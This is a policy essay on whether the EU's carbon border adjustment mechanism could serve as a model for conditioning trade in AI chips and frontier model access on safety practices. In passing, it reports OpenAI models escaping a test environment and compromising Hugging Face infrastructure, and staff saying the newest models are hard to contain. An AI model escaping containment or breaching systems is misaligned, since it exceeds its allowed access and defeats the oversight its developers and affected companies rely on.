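# The EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism as a model for conditioning trade in AI chips and frontier models on safety

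## What a border adjustment is, and what an AI version would mean

The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is a European Union law that makes importers pay for the greenhouse gases emitted in producing certain goods, including steel, cement and aluminium. Its purpose, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), is to make non-EU producers "face the same carbon costs as EU producers" when they sell in the EU. Governments writing safety rules for artificial intelligence have a similar worry. If one country requires its AI developers to test their models, guard them against theft and report accidents, the work and its dangers may move to a country that does not. An AI version of CBAM would require a company to show that it follows safety rules like those of the country imposing them before it could buy advanced AI chips or sell access to a powerful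 model.

Border adjustments are older than climate policy. Countries with a value-added tax charge it on imports and refund it on exports. The Niskanen Center, a US think tank, explains that this neither encourages nor discourages trade as long as the rates match. But a border adjustment needs a domestic policy to adjust for. The Cato Institute classes a charge on imports with no domestic counterpart as a protectionist tariff, and says most current US border adjustment bills fit that description. *Border Carbon Adjustments* (Burton, Windorf and Ye, 2026) describes one of them, the Foreign Pollution Fee Act of 2025, which would charge imports according to how much dirtier their production is than American production, while American producers would pay no carbon price. By the same test, a government that required safety practices of foreign AI developers but not of its own would be creating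 an ordinary trade barrier.

### Carbon pricing and carbon leakage

The domestic half of CBAM is the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS). It started in 2005, and the World Bank's *ETS EU* lists it as the oldest cap-and-trade system in force. The EU caps the total emissions of power stations, heavy industry, shipping and flights within Europe, and lowers the cap every year. A company must hand over one allowance for each tonne of CO2 equivalent it emits (a measure that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect). Companies that can cut emissions cheaply need fewer allowances and can sell their spare ones to companies that need more. Companies currently buy about 57% of allowances at auction and get the rest free, according to Dwyer (2026), *Q&A: What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action*. Emissions from the sectors in the system have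 fallen by more than half since 2005, according to the European Commission's *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*.

The problem with a carbon price that stops at the border is easiest to see with steel. Suppose an EU mill can deliver a tonne of steel for €600 before any carbon cost and emits 2 tonnes of CO2 making it. One foreign mill can deliver the same steel for €650 but emits 2.5 tonnes. Another charges €660 and emits 1 tonne. These figures are illustrative. The carbon price used here, €75 per tonne of CO2, is rounded from the €75.36 that euenergy.live's *EU ETS explained 2026* gives as the CBAM price for the first quarter of 2026.

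| Price of one tonne of steel in the EU | EU mill | Foreign mill | Cleaner foreign mill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No carbon price anywhere | €600 | €650 | €660 |
| Carbon price inside the EU only | €750 | €650 | €660 |
| Carbon price inside the EU and at the border | €750 | €837.50 | €735 |

With no carbon price, the EU mill gets the order. Once it alone pays for carbon, the dirtier foreign mill undercuts it by €100. The EU's emissions then fall by 2 tonnes, while the world's rise by half a tonne. This shift of production and its emissions to countries with weaker carbon rules is called carbon leakage. With the border adjustment in the last row, the dirtier mill loses its advantage, and the cleaner foreign mill beats the European one. So a border adjustment can still let imports compete, and it gives foreign producers a reason to cut their emissions.

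It is less clear how much leakage happens in practice. Burton and colleagues report that most studies have found little, but many of those studies date from years when carbon prices were low and exemptions generous, and more recent work finds significant leakage in small, open economies. The EU has also tried to prevent leakage by giving free allowances, up to a benchmark, to sectors it officially lists as at risk. The benchmark is the average emissions intensity of the most efficient 10% of plants, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). The European Commission values the free allowances of 2013 to 2025 at about €255 billion. The EU designed CBAM to replace these allowances.

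### What CBAM does, and when

CBAM applies to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. An importer calculates its goods' embedded emissions, meaning the greenhouse gases released in producing them and some of their inputs. It buys one CBAM certificate for each tonne of emissions it must pay for, at a price tied to the ETS allowance price. It can deduct a carbon price the producer has already paid abroad.

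The EU phased this in slowly, on dates set out in Kamau and Orer's *A Guide to the EU CBAM*. From 1 October 2023, importers had to report embedded emissions but not pay for them. They became financially liable on 1 January 2026, and since then only authorised importers may bring in the goods, apart from small quantities. Certificates go on sale on 1 February 2027, and the first annual declaration, for goods imported in 2026, is due on 30 September 2027. The first bills are small because importers pay on only 2.5% of embedded emissions for 2026. That share rises to 48.5% for 2030 and 100% for 2034, as the EU withdraws free allowances from its own producers. For the dirtier foreign steel in the example, the 2026 charge is less than €5 a tonne rather than €187.50.

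The schedule may slip further. In July 2026 the Commission proposed keeping some free allowances until 2038 and slowing CBAM's phase-in, as Dwyer describes. In late November member states were still fighting over the carbon market's future, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026). CBAM's scope is growing nonetheless. On 1 December negotiators agreed to add 417 products made largely of steel, iron or aluminium from 2028, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). The deal still needs formal adoption. Under current law, eleven years separate the first reports from the full charge, and an AI measure on that timetable would come into force many model generations too late.

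### From chip to API

AI also has a supply chain. It starts with specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres and often rent out by the hour. A developer uses these chips for a training run, a long computation that adjusts the numbers inside a model until it performs well. The size of the run is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. The run produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers, and anyone who holds that file can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them and sell API access, which lets customers send requests over a network and get answers back without ever holding the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available.

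A few countries hold most of this chain. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as American and DeepSeek and Alibaba as Chinese, and place France's Mistral in a second tier. They note that most other countries have to rent advanced chips from abroad.

The links differ in how they cross a border. Chips are physical goods that pass through customs, but weights can be sent as a file, and API access does not pass through customs at all. A company can also train a model on chips in another country without importing any. The emissions that concern the EU come from making steel, and the practices that concern an AI regulator mostly happen while a developer trains, tests and secures a model. On that reading, API access corresponds to the imported steel, and the chip is closer to the blast furnace, a piece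 of equipment whose sale CBAM does not regulate.

### Charges, standards and export conditions

People in this debate tend to use "border adjustment" for three different instruments. The simplest is a charge on imports: the foreign producer may sell whatever it likes, but the importer pays more for the worse product. CBAM is mainly a charge of this kind. For AI, Irwin and colleagues propose a similarly structured "token tax" on model use (tokens are the fragments of text by which developers bill their customers). At a 10% rate, a provider billing $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer is, wherever the model runs. But they designed the tax to protect tax revenue and living standards, and its rate would not depend on how careful the developer is.

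A government can instead set a standard that imports must meet and bar products that fail it, regardless of payment. The EU already has the beginnings of this for AI. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commit to a written framework for managing severe risks, which they must confirm at least two weeks before placing a model on the EU market. American companies are subject to these rules too. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI reported the events to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

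The last instrument, an export condition, is a rule about who may receive a country's products and on what terms. One example is the Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion, which Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* describes as a worldwide licensing regime for advanced chips and closed AI models. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the administration has since turned to its own controls on who may access frontier models and how.

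Real measures can combine a charge with a requirement. Only authorised importers may bring in CBAM goods, so Kamau and Orer expect many American exporters to experience CBAM less as a customs charge than as a "condition of market access". Burton and colleagues describe a performance standard with a fee, under which domestic and foreign producers pay only for emissions above a benchmark.

### A buyer's power and a supplier's power

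CBAM works because the EU is a large customer. Exporters adopt its methods of counting carbon to keep their sales there. *When Climate Standards Become Trade Rules* (Wang, 2026) treats this as an example of the "Brussels Effect", in which EU rules spread because foreign companies want to sell in the EU. But only about 4% of China's steel exports go to the EU, by Wang's figures, so most Chinese steelmakers can ignore CBAM for now. Foreign governments can also resist. When the EU tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions, other large economies pushed back until it narrowed the scheme.

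Chip and model export rules rely on the power of a supplier rather than a buyer, and that power depends on customers having no other source. Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, notes that countries dissatisfied with US products might build their own systems or buy Chinese ones. A steelmaker shut out of the EU looks for other customers, but a country shut out of the chip market has a reason to start making chips, and if it succeeds, the supplier permanently loses its power.

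The change of direction also alters what can be checked. Steel's emissions have already occurred by the time it reaches the border, so an inspector can ask for the plant's records. A chip leaves the exporting country before the training run happens, so the exporter has only the buyer's promise and any means it has of monitoring or disabling the chip later. API access falls between the two, because the model has already been trained but the developer can still change it and the customer can still misuse it.

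The EU has mainly a buyer's power over AI, though the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines that chip factories depend on, is a large exception. The United States has both a buyer's power, as a big market, and a supplier's power, as the home of most frontier developers. Lessons from CBAM therefore apply most directly to rules on selling model access into a market, and much less directly to chip exports, where most of the policy has been so far.

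### The case for an AI version, and who has made it

Suppose a government requires its own frontier developers to test their models, maintain security and report incidents. Meeting these requirements takes money and time, and rivals abroad can skip them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that taxes on data centres would push computing into other jurisdictions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, similarly warns that a country acting alone would drive high-risk projects to places with less scrutiny. To prevent this, the government extends its requirements to anyone who sells model access in its market or buys the country's chips. It accepts evidence from independent verifiers and makes the least favourable assumptions about companies that supply none, much as the EU assigns punitive emissions figures to goods without verified data.

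Domestic developers could then be careful without losing sales at home to less careful foreign rivals, and foreign developers would gain access to the market by being careful too. The government could begin without waiting for a treaty. Unlike export controls drawn up by country, the rule would depend on each developer's conduct, so a careful laboratory in a distrusted country could qualify and a careless one in an allied country could fail.

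Economic modelling gives this some support. Researchers writing in Fast Company Middle East describe a model in which a well-calibrated common rule lets each of two firms invest in safety knowing that the other must too. In some settings, customers got safer and better products and both firms made more money. A weak rule aimed only at downstream applications could have the opposite effect and let large AI providers do less. But the favourable result assumes a regulator with authority over both firms. A border measure has to get the same assurance from a firm whose only tie to the regulator is that it wants to buy or sell something.

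As of December 2026, no published scheme appears to apply CBAM itself to AI, though an informal version may well exist on a blog or forum. Several proposals come close. In the closest, Trager, Harack, Reuel and their co-authors (2023) suggest certifying whole jurisdictions and backing the certificates with import and export restrictions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes widening access to chips that carry tamper-resistant compliance modules. Neither proposal includes a price that varies with the quality of a developer's safety practice.

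Other proposals include a price but no border adjustment. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable compute permits, with safer developers needing fewer permits for the same training run. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) also borrows from carbon markets, but to make AI more efficient, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* raises the possibility of a higher tax on systems that fail a public standard. To charge such a price at the border, customs officers would need a quantity to multiply it by, as they have with tonnes of CO2. Compute is the obvious candidate because data centres already meter it, but Christoph, who recommends it, concedes that "compute is not harm".

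## Checking that a border measure fits the problem

Border adjustments suit problems of a particular shape. Resources for the Future's *Carbon Border Adjustments* would cover goods that trade in highly competitive world markets, that home producers must spend heavily to clean up, and whose imported versions carry much more carbon. Put more generally, so that it can apply to AI as well, the case for a border adjustment rests on five premises:

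1. Home producers bear a cost that foreign producers avoid.
2. Business moves abroad because of that cost.
3. The harm is the same wherever production happens.
4. The producer needs to get its product across the border to earn its return.
5. The attribute that the government regulates stays attached to the product.

Steel meets all five premises fairly well, although the evidence that business moves is more mixed than the political argument suggests. Frontier AI clearly meets only the premise about harm, and only for some harms.

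### What the rules cost home producers

The Bundesbank's *Climate policy is costly for firms* (2026) found that recent changes in EU carbon pricing measurably hurt the finances of regulated firms, though by a manageable amount. Free allowances have reduced what carbon pricing costs firms, but they have also weakened the incentive to cut emissions. According to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, industrial emissions fell by less than 9% between 2013 and 2022, compared with nearly 30% in the more strictly regulated energy sector.

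For AI, published estimates of compliance costs vary widely. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) puts the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act at up to €400,000, or 17% of development costs. But *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 estimate for AI systems, which predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost for those models at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in each one.

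The Future Society, an advocacy group, based its estimate of compliance costs on the strictest draft then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would add five staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, pay for an outside evaluation, and write technical documentation. The total was about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. Compliance costs fall as a percentage of investment as models grow, because investment rises much faster.

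This estimate is old, and the group used it to argue for stricter rules. Even so, the cost would have to be far higher to matter much at the frontier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier training programme at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, and cites projections of one to three billion dollars per model by late 2027. Ten times The Future Society's estimate would still be only a few per cent of a $500 million programme.

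Delay could cost much more than paperwork. If a new model would bring its developer an extra €100 million a month (an invented figure), a three-month delay would cost €300 million, about 200 times The Future Society's highest compliance estimate. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI told her that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. The cost of such delays is unknown, but it probably matters more than any of the compliance estimates.

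It is also unclear whether foreign rivals escape these costs. The EU's rules already bind American developers that sell there, so a border measure would gain a European developer little at home. The delays that Mills describes are company policy, so domestic rivals can skip them as easily as foreign ones. Until a government makes such precautions compulsory, it has no domestic rule to adjust for at the border.

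### Whether business moves

Economists usually measure carbon leakage by dividing the extra emissions abroad by the emissions cut at home. In the steel example, this rate was 125% (2.5 tonnes divided by 2), but most estimates are far lower.

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews studies of carbon markets around the world. Across 25 studies that modelled leakage in advance, the rate ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27.27%. A negative rate means that emissions abroad fell too, for instance because cleaner technology spread. A border adjustment lowered the modelled rate by about 8 percentage points. Most of the leakage remained, partly because a border charge doesn't stop coal and gas from getting cheaper for everyone else when Europe burns less of them.

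Studies that looked for leakage afterwards, in real data, found something different. Chen and colleagues pooled the more reliable ones:

| Where leakage might appear | Evidence pooled | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International trade in goods | 13 estimates from 3 studies | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |
| Electricity trade between US states | 60 estimates from 4 studies | 0.22 (−0.03 to 0.46) |
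| Emissions moved between sites of one company | 4 studies | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Investment | 25 estimates from 4 studies | 1.07 (0.54 to 1.59) |

The studies behind these effects use different measures, and the effects are not leakage rates, so comparing their sizes across rows is not very informative. It matters more whether each interval includes zero, because if it does, the data are consistent with no leakage. Only the interval for investment excludes zero.

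The models predict that more than a quarter of the benefit leaks away, but the trade data show almost no leakage. Chen and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. Free allowances shielded industry in most of the years studied, and trade statistics are too coarse to detect one company's change of plan. Many models also assume that capital cannot move, so they leave out investment, the one channel where the pooled data show clear leakage. In China's pilot carbon markets, investment shifted within about three years at an average price of only $5 a tonne.

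More detailed data also show leakage in trade. Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025), in *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, used French customs records to compare imports of goods that the EU's carbon market regulates with imports of other goods. They estimate that the market raised the average French manufacturer's share of regulated imports bought outside the EU from 29.7% to 34%. The shift became statistically significant only in 2013, which helps explain why an earlier study of 2004 to 2011 missed it.

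Estimates of how much CBAM adds to the emissions cuts from a carbon price disagree even more. In simulations by Coster and colleagues, a €100 carbon price cut the emissions in French manufacturers' inputs by 0.67 million tonnes, and adding a border charge raised the cut to 4.97 million, about seven times as much. In *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms*, Clausing, Colmer and colleagues (2025) modelled the world's steel and aluminium plants under a $100 carbon price in Europe. Global emissions fell by 17.12 million tonnes without a border charge and by 18.45 million with one, only 8% more. Much of the gap arises because a mill can sell its high-emission steel elsewhere when French companies stop buying it, and only the global model counts those emissions.

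Evidence of this kind is much harder to find for AI. The warnings of relocation from Heim and colleagues and from *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* are predictions. The compliance estimates above don't count developers or training runs that moved abroad because of safety rules, though a study that does may exist. Some evidence suggests that developers hold products back, including a finding reported in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026), but that finding concerns privacy rules rather than safety rules. Holding products back also differs from leakage, because European customers get the product late or not at all, and a less careful foreign version doesn't necessarily replace it.

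*Red Teaming AI Policy* describes another possible response, in which a company stays where it is and complies with the letter of the law while avoiding as much of its substance as possible. If AI follows the same pattern as carbon, relocation will probably show first in where companies choose to build their next data centres, well before any change in who sells models to whom.

### Where the harm falls

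A tonne of CO2 warms the planet equally whether a factory in Germany or India emits it. Some harms from AI are more local, such as when a chatbot gives its users bad medical advice, so a government can protect its own public from them with an ordinary product rule, whatever the developer does elsewhere.

The case for using trade rules to regulate foreign AI laboratories depends on harms that cross borders, such as cyberattacks, engineered diseases or a model that escapes its developer's control. Like the harm from carbon emissions, these can occur without a sale. Mills, for example, attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to unreleased models. For these dangers, AI fits the premise of a border measure about as well as carbon does.

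### Whether producers need the border

CBAM's influence depends on foreign producers wanting to sell to the EU, and some of the goods it covers are rarely exported. According to Clausing and colleagues, producers worldwide export 60% of their fertiliser, 41% of their aluminium and 23% of their steel, but only 2% of their cement and electricity and 0.1% of their hydrogen. Cement accounts for 6% of global emissions, and a border charge can affect very little of that.

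The equivalent figure for AI would be the share of each developer's revenue that comes from abroad, which a government should find out before designing a border measure. American and Chinese developers have very large home markets. They can also profit from a model without selling access to it, by using it in their own research or selling what it produces. A developer in a country that makes no advanced chips does depend on trade, because it has to import its hardware.

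### What stays attached to the product

The buyer of a tonne of steel can melt it down or paint it green, and its embedded emissions stay the same.

The emissions from making a shipment of steel are fixed once the steel is made, whereas a developer's safety record is only partly fixed. The record of testing a model for dangerous abilities before release won't change, but the developer can change the model behind an API the day after the test, and anyone who gets hold of the weights can train the safeguards away. The developer also has to maintain its security to keep preventing theft. An AI certificate would therefore need an expiry date or conditions that continue after the sale, neither of which CBAM needs for steel.

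### Models that never leave the developer

The hardest case for an AI border measure is a dangerous model that its developer never sells. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. One option is to offer customers products for business, science or mathematics and keep the most capable models inside the company.

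Withholding a model from the public removes some dangers, since criminals cannot simply subscribe to it, but it does not help if the developer fails to control the model. Mills's sources described the newest models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

A market-access condition doesn't cover a model that its developer only uses internally. EU law already has this gap. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes those in research or development before then. A border measure could make the problem slightly worse, because if selling a model brings inspections and using it internally does not, the developer has one more reason not to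 sell it.

One way around this is to regulate the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that frontier rules should often focus on a developer's procedures and activities, and that its total spending on AI research or computing could trigger them. Under a similar border measure, a developer that wanted to sell any model in the market would have to show that it handles all its models carefully, including those it keeps to itself. This would cover internal models at any company that wants foreign customers for something else. It would also go well beyond CBAM, which charges only for the steel a mill sends to the EU, not for the rest of its output.

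A border measure on AI models would miss a developer that sells nothing abroad, such as a military laboratory. Conditions on chip exports might reach that laboratory if it depends on imported chips, but not if it is in the country that supplies them.

Theft is an even harder problem for a border measure. A thief who copies a model's weights has not paid for the training, needs no licence and will not declare the weights at customs. A rule can only help before the theft, while a government can still make the developer's access to chips or customers conditional on good security.

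### How much partial coverage is worth

Supporters of an AI border measure can fairly reply that CBAM also misses most of the problem, yet many people still think it useful. It charges nothing for steel that foreign mills sell at home or to third countries, and it does not help European exporters compete abroad. Carbon Brief's *Can 'carbon border adjustment mechanisms' help tackle climate change?* (2024) cites a European Commission estimate that CBAM would cut global emissions from the affected industries by 0.4% by 2030. Moore (2026), in *Policy Design Issues for Border Carbon Adjustments*, expects CBAM to lower China's emissions by only a few million tonnes. Ian Mitchell of the Center for Global Development told Carbon Brief that most of the affected trade would go elsewhere, yet he called CBAM "extremely important and valuable" because it establishes the principle of carbon pricing.

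The reply works for carbon because emissions add up, so each tonne a covered mill avoids is a gain whatever the other mills do. Whether it works for AI depends on who poses the risk. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 9.6%. If a border measure reaches eight of them and cuts each one's risk by 90%, the chance of at least one disaster falls to about 2.8%, which would be an excellent result for a partial measure.

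Now suppose that the two developers the measure misses each pose a 4% risk, and the other eight only 0.25% each. The total starts at almost the same level, 9.7%, but the measure lowers it only to 8.0%. Nobody knows the true figures, but Mills reports that companies are keeping some models in-house because they have struggled to make them safe, and that these models are more powerful than the ones they sell. This suggests that the second case is closer to the truth.

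## Deciding what is covered and who must answer for it

Companies importing goods into the EU already declare an eight-digit customs code for them, and CBAM lists the codes it applies to. Codes beginning with 7208, for example, cover wide hot-rolled steel. Customs officers and importers can therefore tell whether a shipment is covered without knowing how steel is made.

Importers have obligations only if they bring in more than 50 tonnes of covered steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser combined in a calendar year. The threshold does not apply to electricity or hydrogen. When the EU adopted it in 2025, the European Commission estimated that it would exempt about 90% of importers and keep about 99% of the emissions in scope. Each exempt importer also does little harm, since 50 tonnes of the dirtier foreign steel in the earlier example account for 125 tonnes of CO2. A size threshold is riskier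 for AI, because a small laboratory could build a dangerous model.

The EU has no authority over a steel mill in India, so it makes the importer liable. The importer must be authorised by a national authority, and an importer based outside the EU must act through a customs representative in the EU, who takes on the liability. The importer still depends on the mill for emissions data. If the mill refuses to supply them, the importer has to use the EU's default value and will usually pay more, which gives it a reason to press the mill or find another supplier.

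### The pressure to cover finished goods

A charge on steel alone gives manufacturers a reason to move the next stage of production abroad. A European machine builder pays more for its steel, whether it buys from a European mill or a foreign one. A competitor outside the EU can build the same machine with uncharged steel and export it to Europe. The 417 products that negotiators agreed on 1 December 2026 to add from 2028 are meant to close this gap. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) lists the criteria for choosing them:

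- Carbon costs make up at least 5% of the product's total cost.
- Imports supply at least 10% of the EU market by volume.
- Making the product causes at least 150,000 tonnes of CO2 emissions.

Suppose a machine contains one tonne of the dirtier foreign steel, on which the full carbon charge would be €187.50. If the machine costs €2,000, that charge is 9.4% of the price and the machine passes the cost test. A more sophisticated machine that contains the same steel but costs €10,000 fails, at 1.9%. Leaving it out is reasonable, since a carbon cost of under 2% will rarely decide where a company builds its factory. Most of the added products are industrial goods, with an average steel and aluminium content of almost 80%. EUbusiness reports that the extension should raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion.

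AI models also go into finished goods. A foreign developer could license its model to a software company, which builds it into an accounting assistant and sells that in Europe. A rule that applied only to companies selling models would not cover the assistant, just as CBAM does not currently cover the machine. The trade intensity test would carry over to AI fairly easily, but the other two tests would need replacing, perhaps with how much the product depends on the model and how much damage the model could do.

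### Performance thresholds for chips

US export rules define the most tightly controlled chips by their performance. The main measure, total processing performance, multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992.

The rule of October 2022 covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then produced the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so Chinese customers could buy it. According to the newsletter AI Central, the Biden administration tightened the controls every year to close such loopholes. In October 2023 it dropped the data-exchange test and added a test of performance relative to chip area,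 which made it harder to get around the rule with many smaller chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls began, but the government required a licence for it anyway in April 2025.

A chip company can design its product around the threshold for coverage, so a government that uses one has to keep revising it or reserve the power to add chips by name. A steelmaker has less room to avoid coverage through redesign, because a coil altered enough to leave its customs category may no longer be what the customer wants.

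A per-chip threshold also ignores quantity, although a training run uses thousands of chips. The withdrawn Framework for AI Diffusion had a closer equivalent to CBAM's 50-tonne threshold. It let a buyer in most countries import chips with a combined performance score of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 Nvidia H100s, without a full licence.

### Thresholds for models

Western legislators have mostly used training compute to decide which models to cover. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the most suitable metric for choosing which models to scrutinise, because it is quantifiable and correlates with capability and risk. Developers can also estimate compute, unlike test scores, before training begins.

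China published a broader set of criteria on 16 October 2026. The Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The magazine writer 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives the draft's thresholds for models:

| Rule | What brings a model into scope |
| --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk tier) | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or designation by the European Commission |
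| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations of training compute |
| China's draft catalogue | Any one of: at least 10^26 operations of training compute; at least 2 trillion parameters; capability in the global top 10 |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count measures a model's size. The Chinese models Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to 荣. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but it meets the capability test because it ranks in the top 10. The draft also covers models of any size trained on data that China classes as "important" or "core".

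A ranking adjusts automatically as the field advances and always covers about the same number of models, while a fixed threshold covers more every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. But under a ranking, a developer cannot know before training where its model will rank, and a model can drop out of the top 10 without becoming less dangerous, because a competitor released a better one. A public ranking also leaves out models that developers keep private.

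### How much compute frontier models use

Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 cast doubt on the higher compute threshold. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said in a social media post that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, in many cases far less. He added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong noted that the figures include the later stages of training and called them bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute.

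A threshold of 10^26 would therefore miss most of a leading developer's models for the year, though it might still catch the most powerful ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers many of the models that the state laws miss, but we can't tell how many from "less than 10^26".

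Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and would soon fall below the EU's threshold as well. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would also cover more models that are well behind the frontier. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it.

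A training compute threshold also ignores the compute a model uses once it is running, which users can increase without changing the amount used in training. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that raising the limit on how much compute AI agents could use on a task changed both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve.

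One alternative is to measure what the training achieved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different capabilities.

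A compute threshold still works as an easy-to-apply first filter, provided that a regulator can add models that fall below it. It works poorly as the only test, and 10^26 operations already looks too high.

### China's line between access and transfer

China's draft also has to define what counts as an export. The Ministry of Commerce's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export, though a company that installs it on its own overseas cloud may get an automatic licence. Selling access through an API, an app or a web page does not count, and neither does a light version that runs on a customer's device.

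The rules are not final. The ministry took comments until 15 November. Until the new catalogue takes effect, exporters only have to register before they transfer a listed technology, license its use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and have since released models openly and licensed them abroad.

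Distinguishing access from transfer makes sense for a government that wants to keep valuable technology, because a developer can cut off a foreign customer's API access at any time. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as an attempt to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and its competition with Washington.

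This line is in the wrong place for a border measure about safety, because a criminal can use an API to plan a cyberattack, and a developer can be careless with a model whose weights never leave its own data centre. The draft is also lenient towards open models. It excludes technology that is already public, and the ministry plans automatic licences for developers that want to publish more, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). So a developer could publish a model worldwide more easily than install it for one foreign customer, even though nobody can recall published weights.

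A government that wanted to protect its public would have to cover both API access and weights, and probably treat weights more strictly.

### Who imports an API call

When a company in Lyon sends a request to a model hosted in Oregon, nobody files a customs declaration, so the government would have to choose who takes on the importer's obligations.

The customer is the most literal choice because it buys from abroad, and like CBAM's importers, it is within the government's reach. But a popular model has millions of customers, most of whom buy very little and know nothing about how the developer trained it. An exemption for small users, similar to CBAM's 50-tonne threshold, would leave mainly large companies, which could at least demand evidence from the developer in their contracts.

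Another candidate is the cloud company that resells the model. Few companies do this, they already keep billing records, and they can switch a model off. If the reseller runs the model in a European data centre, it holds a copy of the weights there, which makes it the closest equivalent to an importer of goods. But many customers buy directly from the developer, and a rule aimed only at resellers would push more of them to do so.

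That leaves the developer, which has the evidence about its own safety practice and receives the money. CBAM charges the importer even though the foreign producer has the emissions data, because the EU has no jurisdiction over the producer's factory. For API access, the government can often make the developer responsible for both the payment and the evidence. The EU already does something similar with value-added tax, requiring foreign companies that sell digital services to European consumers to register and pay the tax themselves. When the customer is a business, the customer normally accounts for the tax. The EU also requires foreign developers of general-purpose AI models to appoint a representative in the EU, with an exception for some open models.

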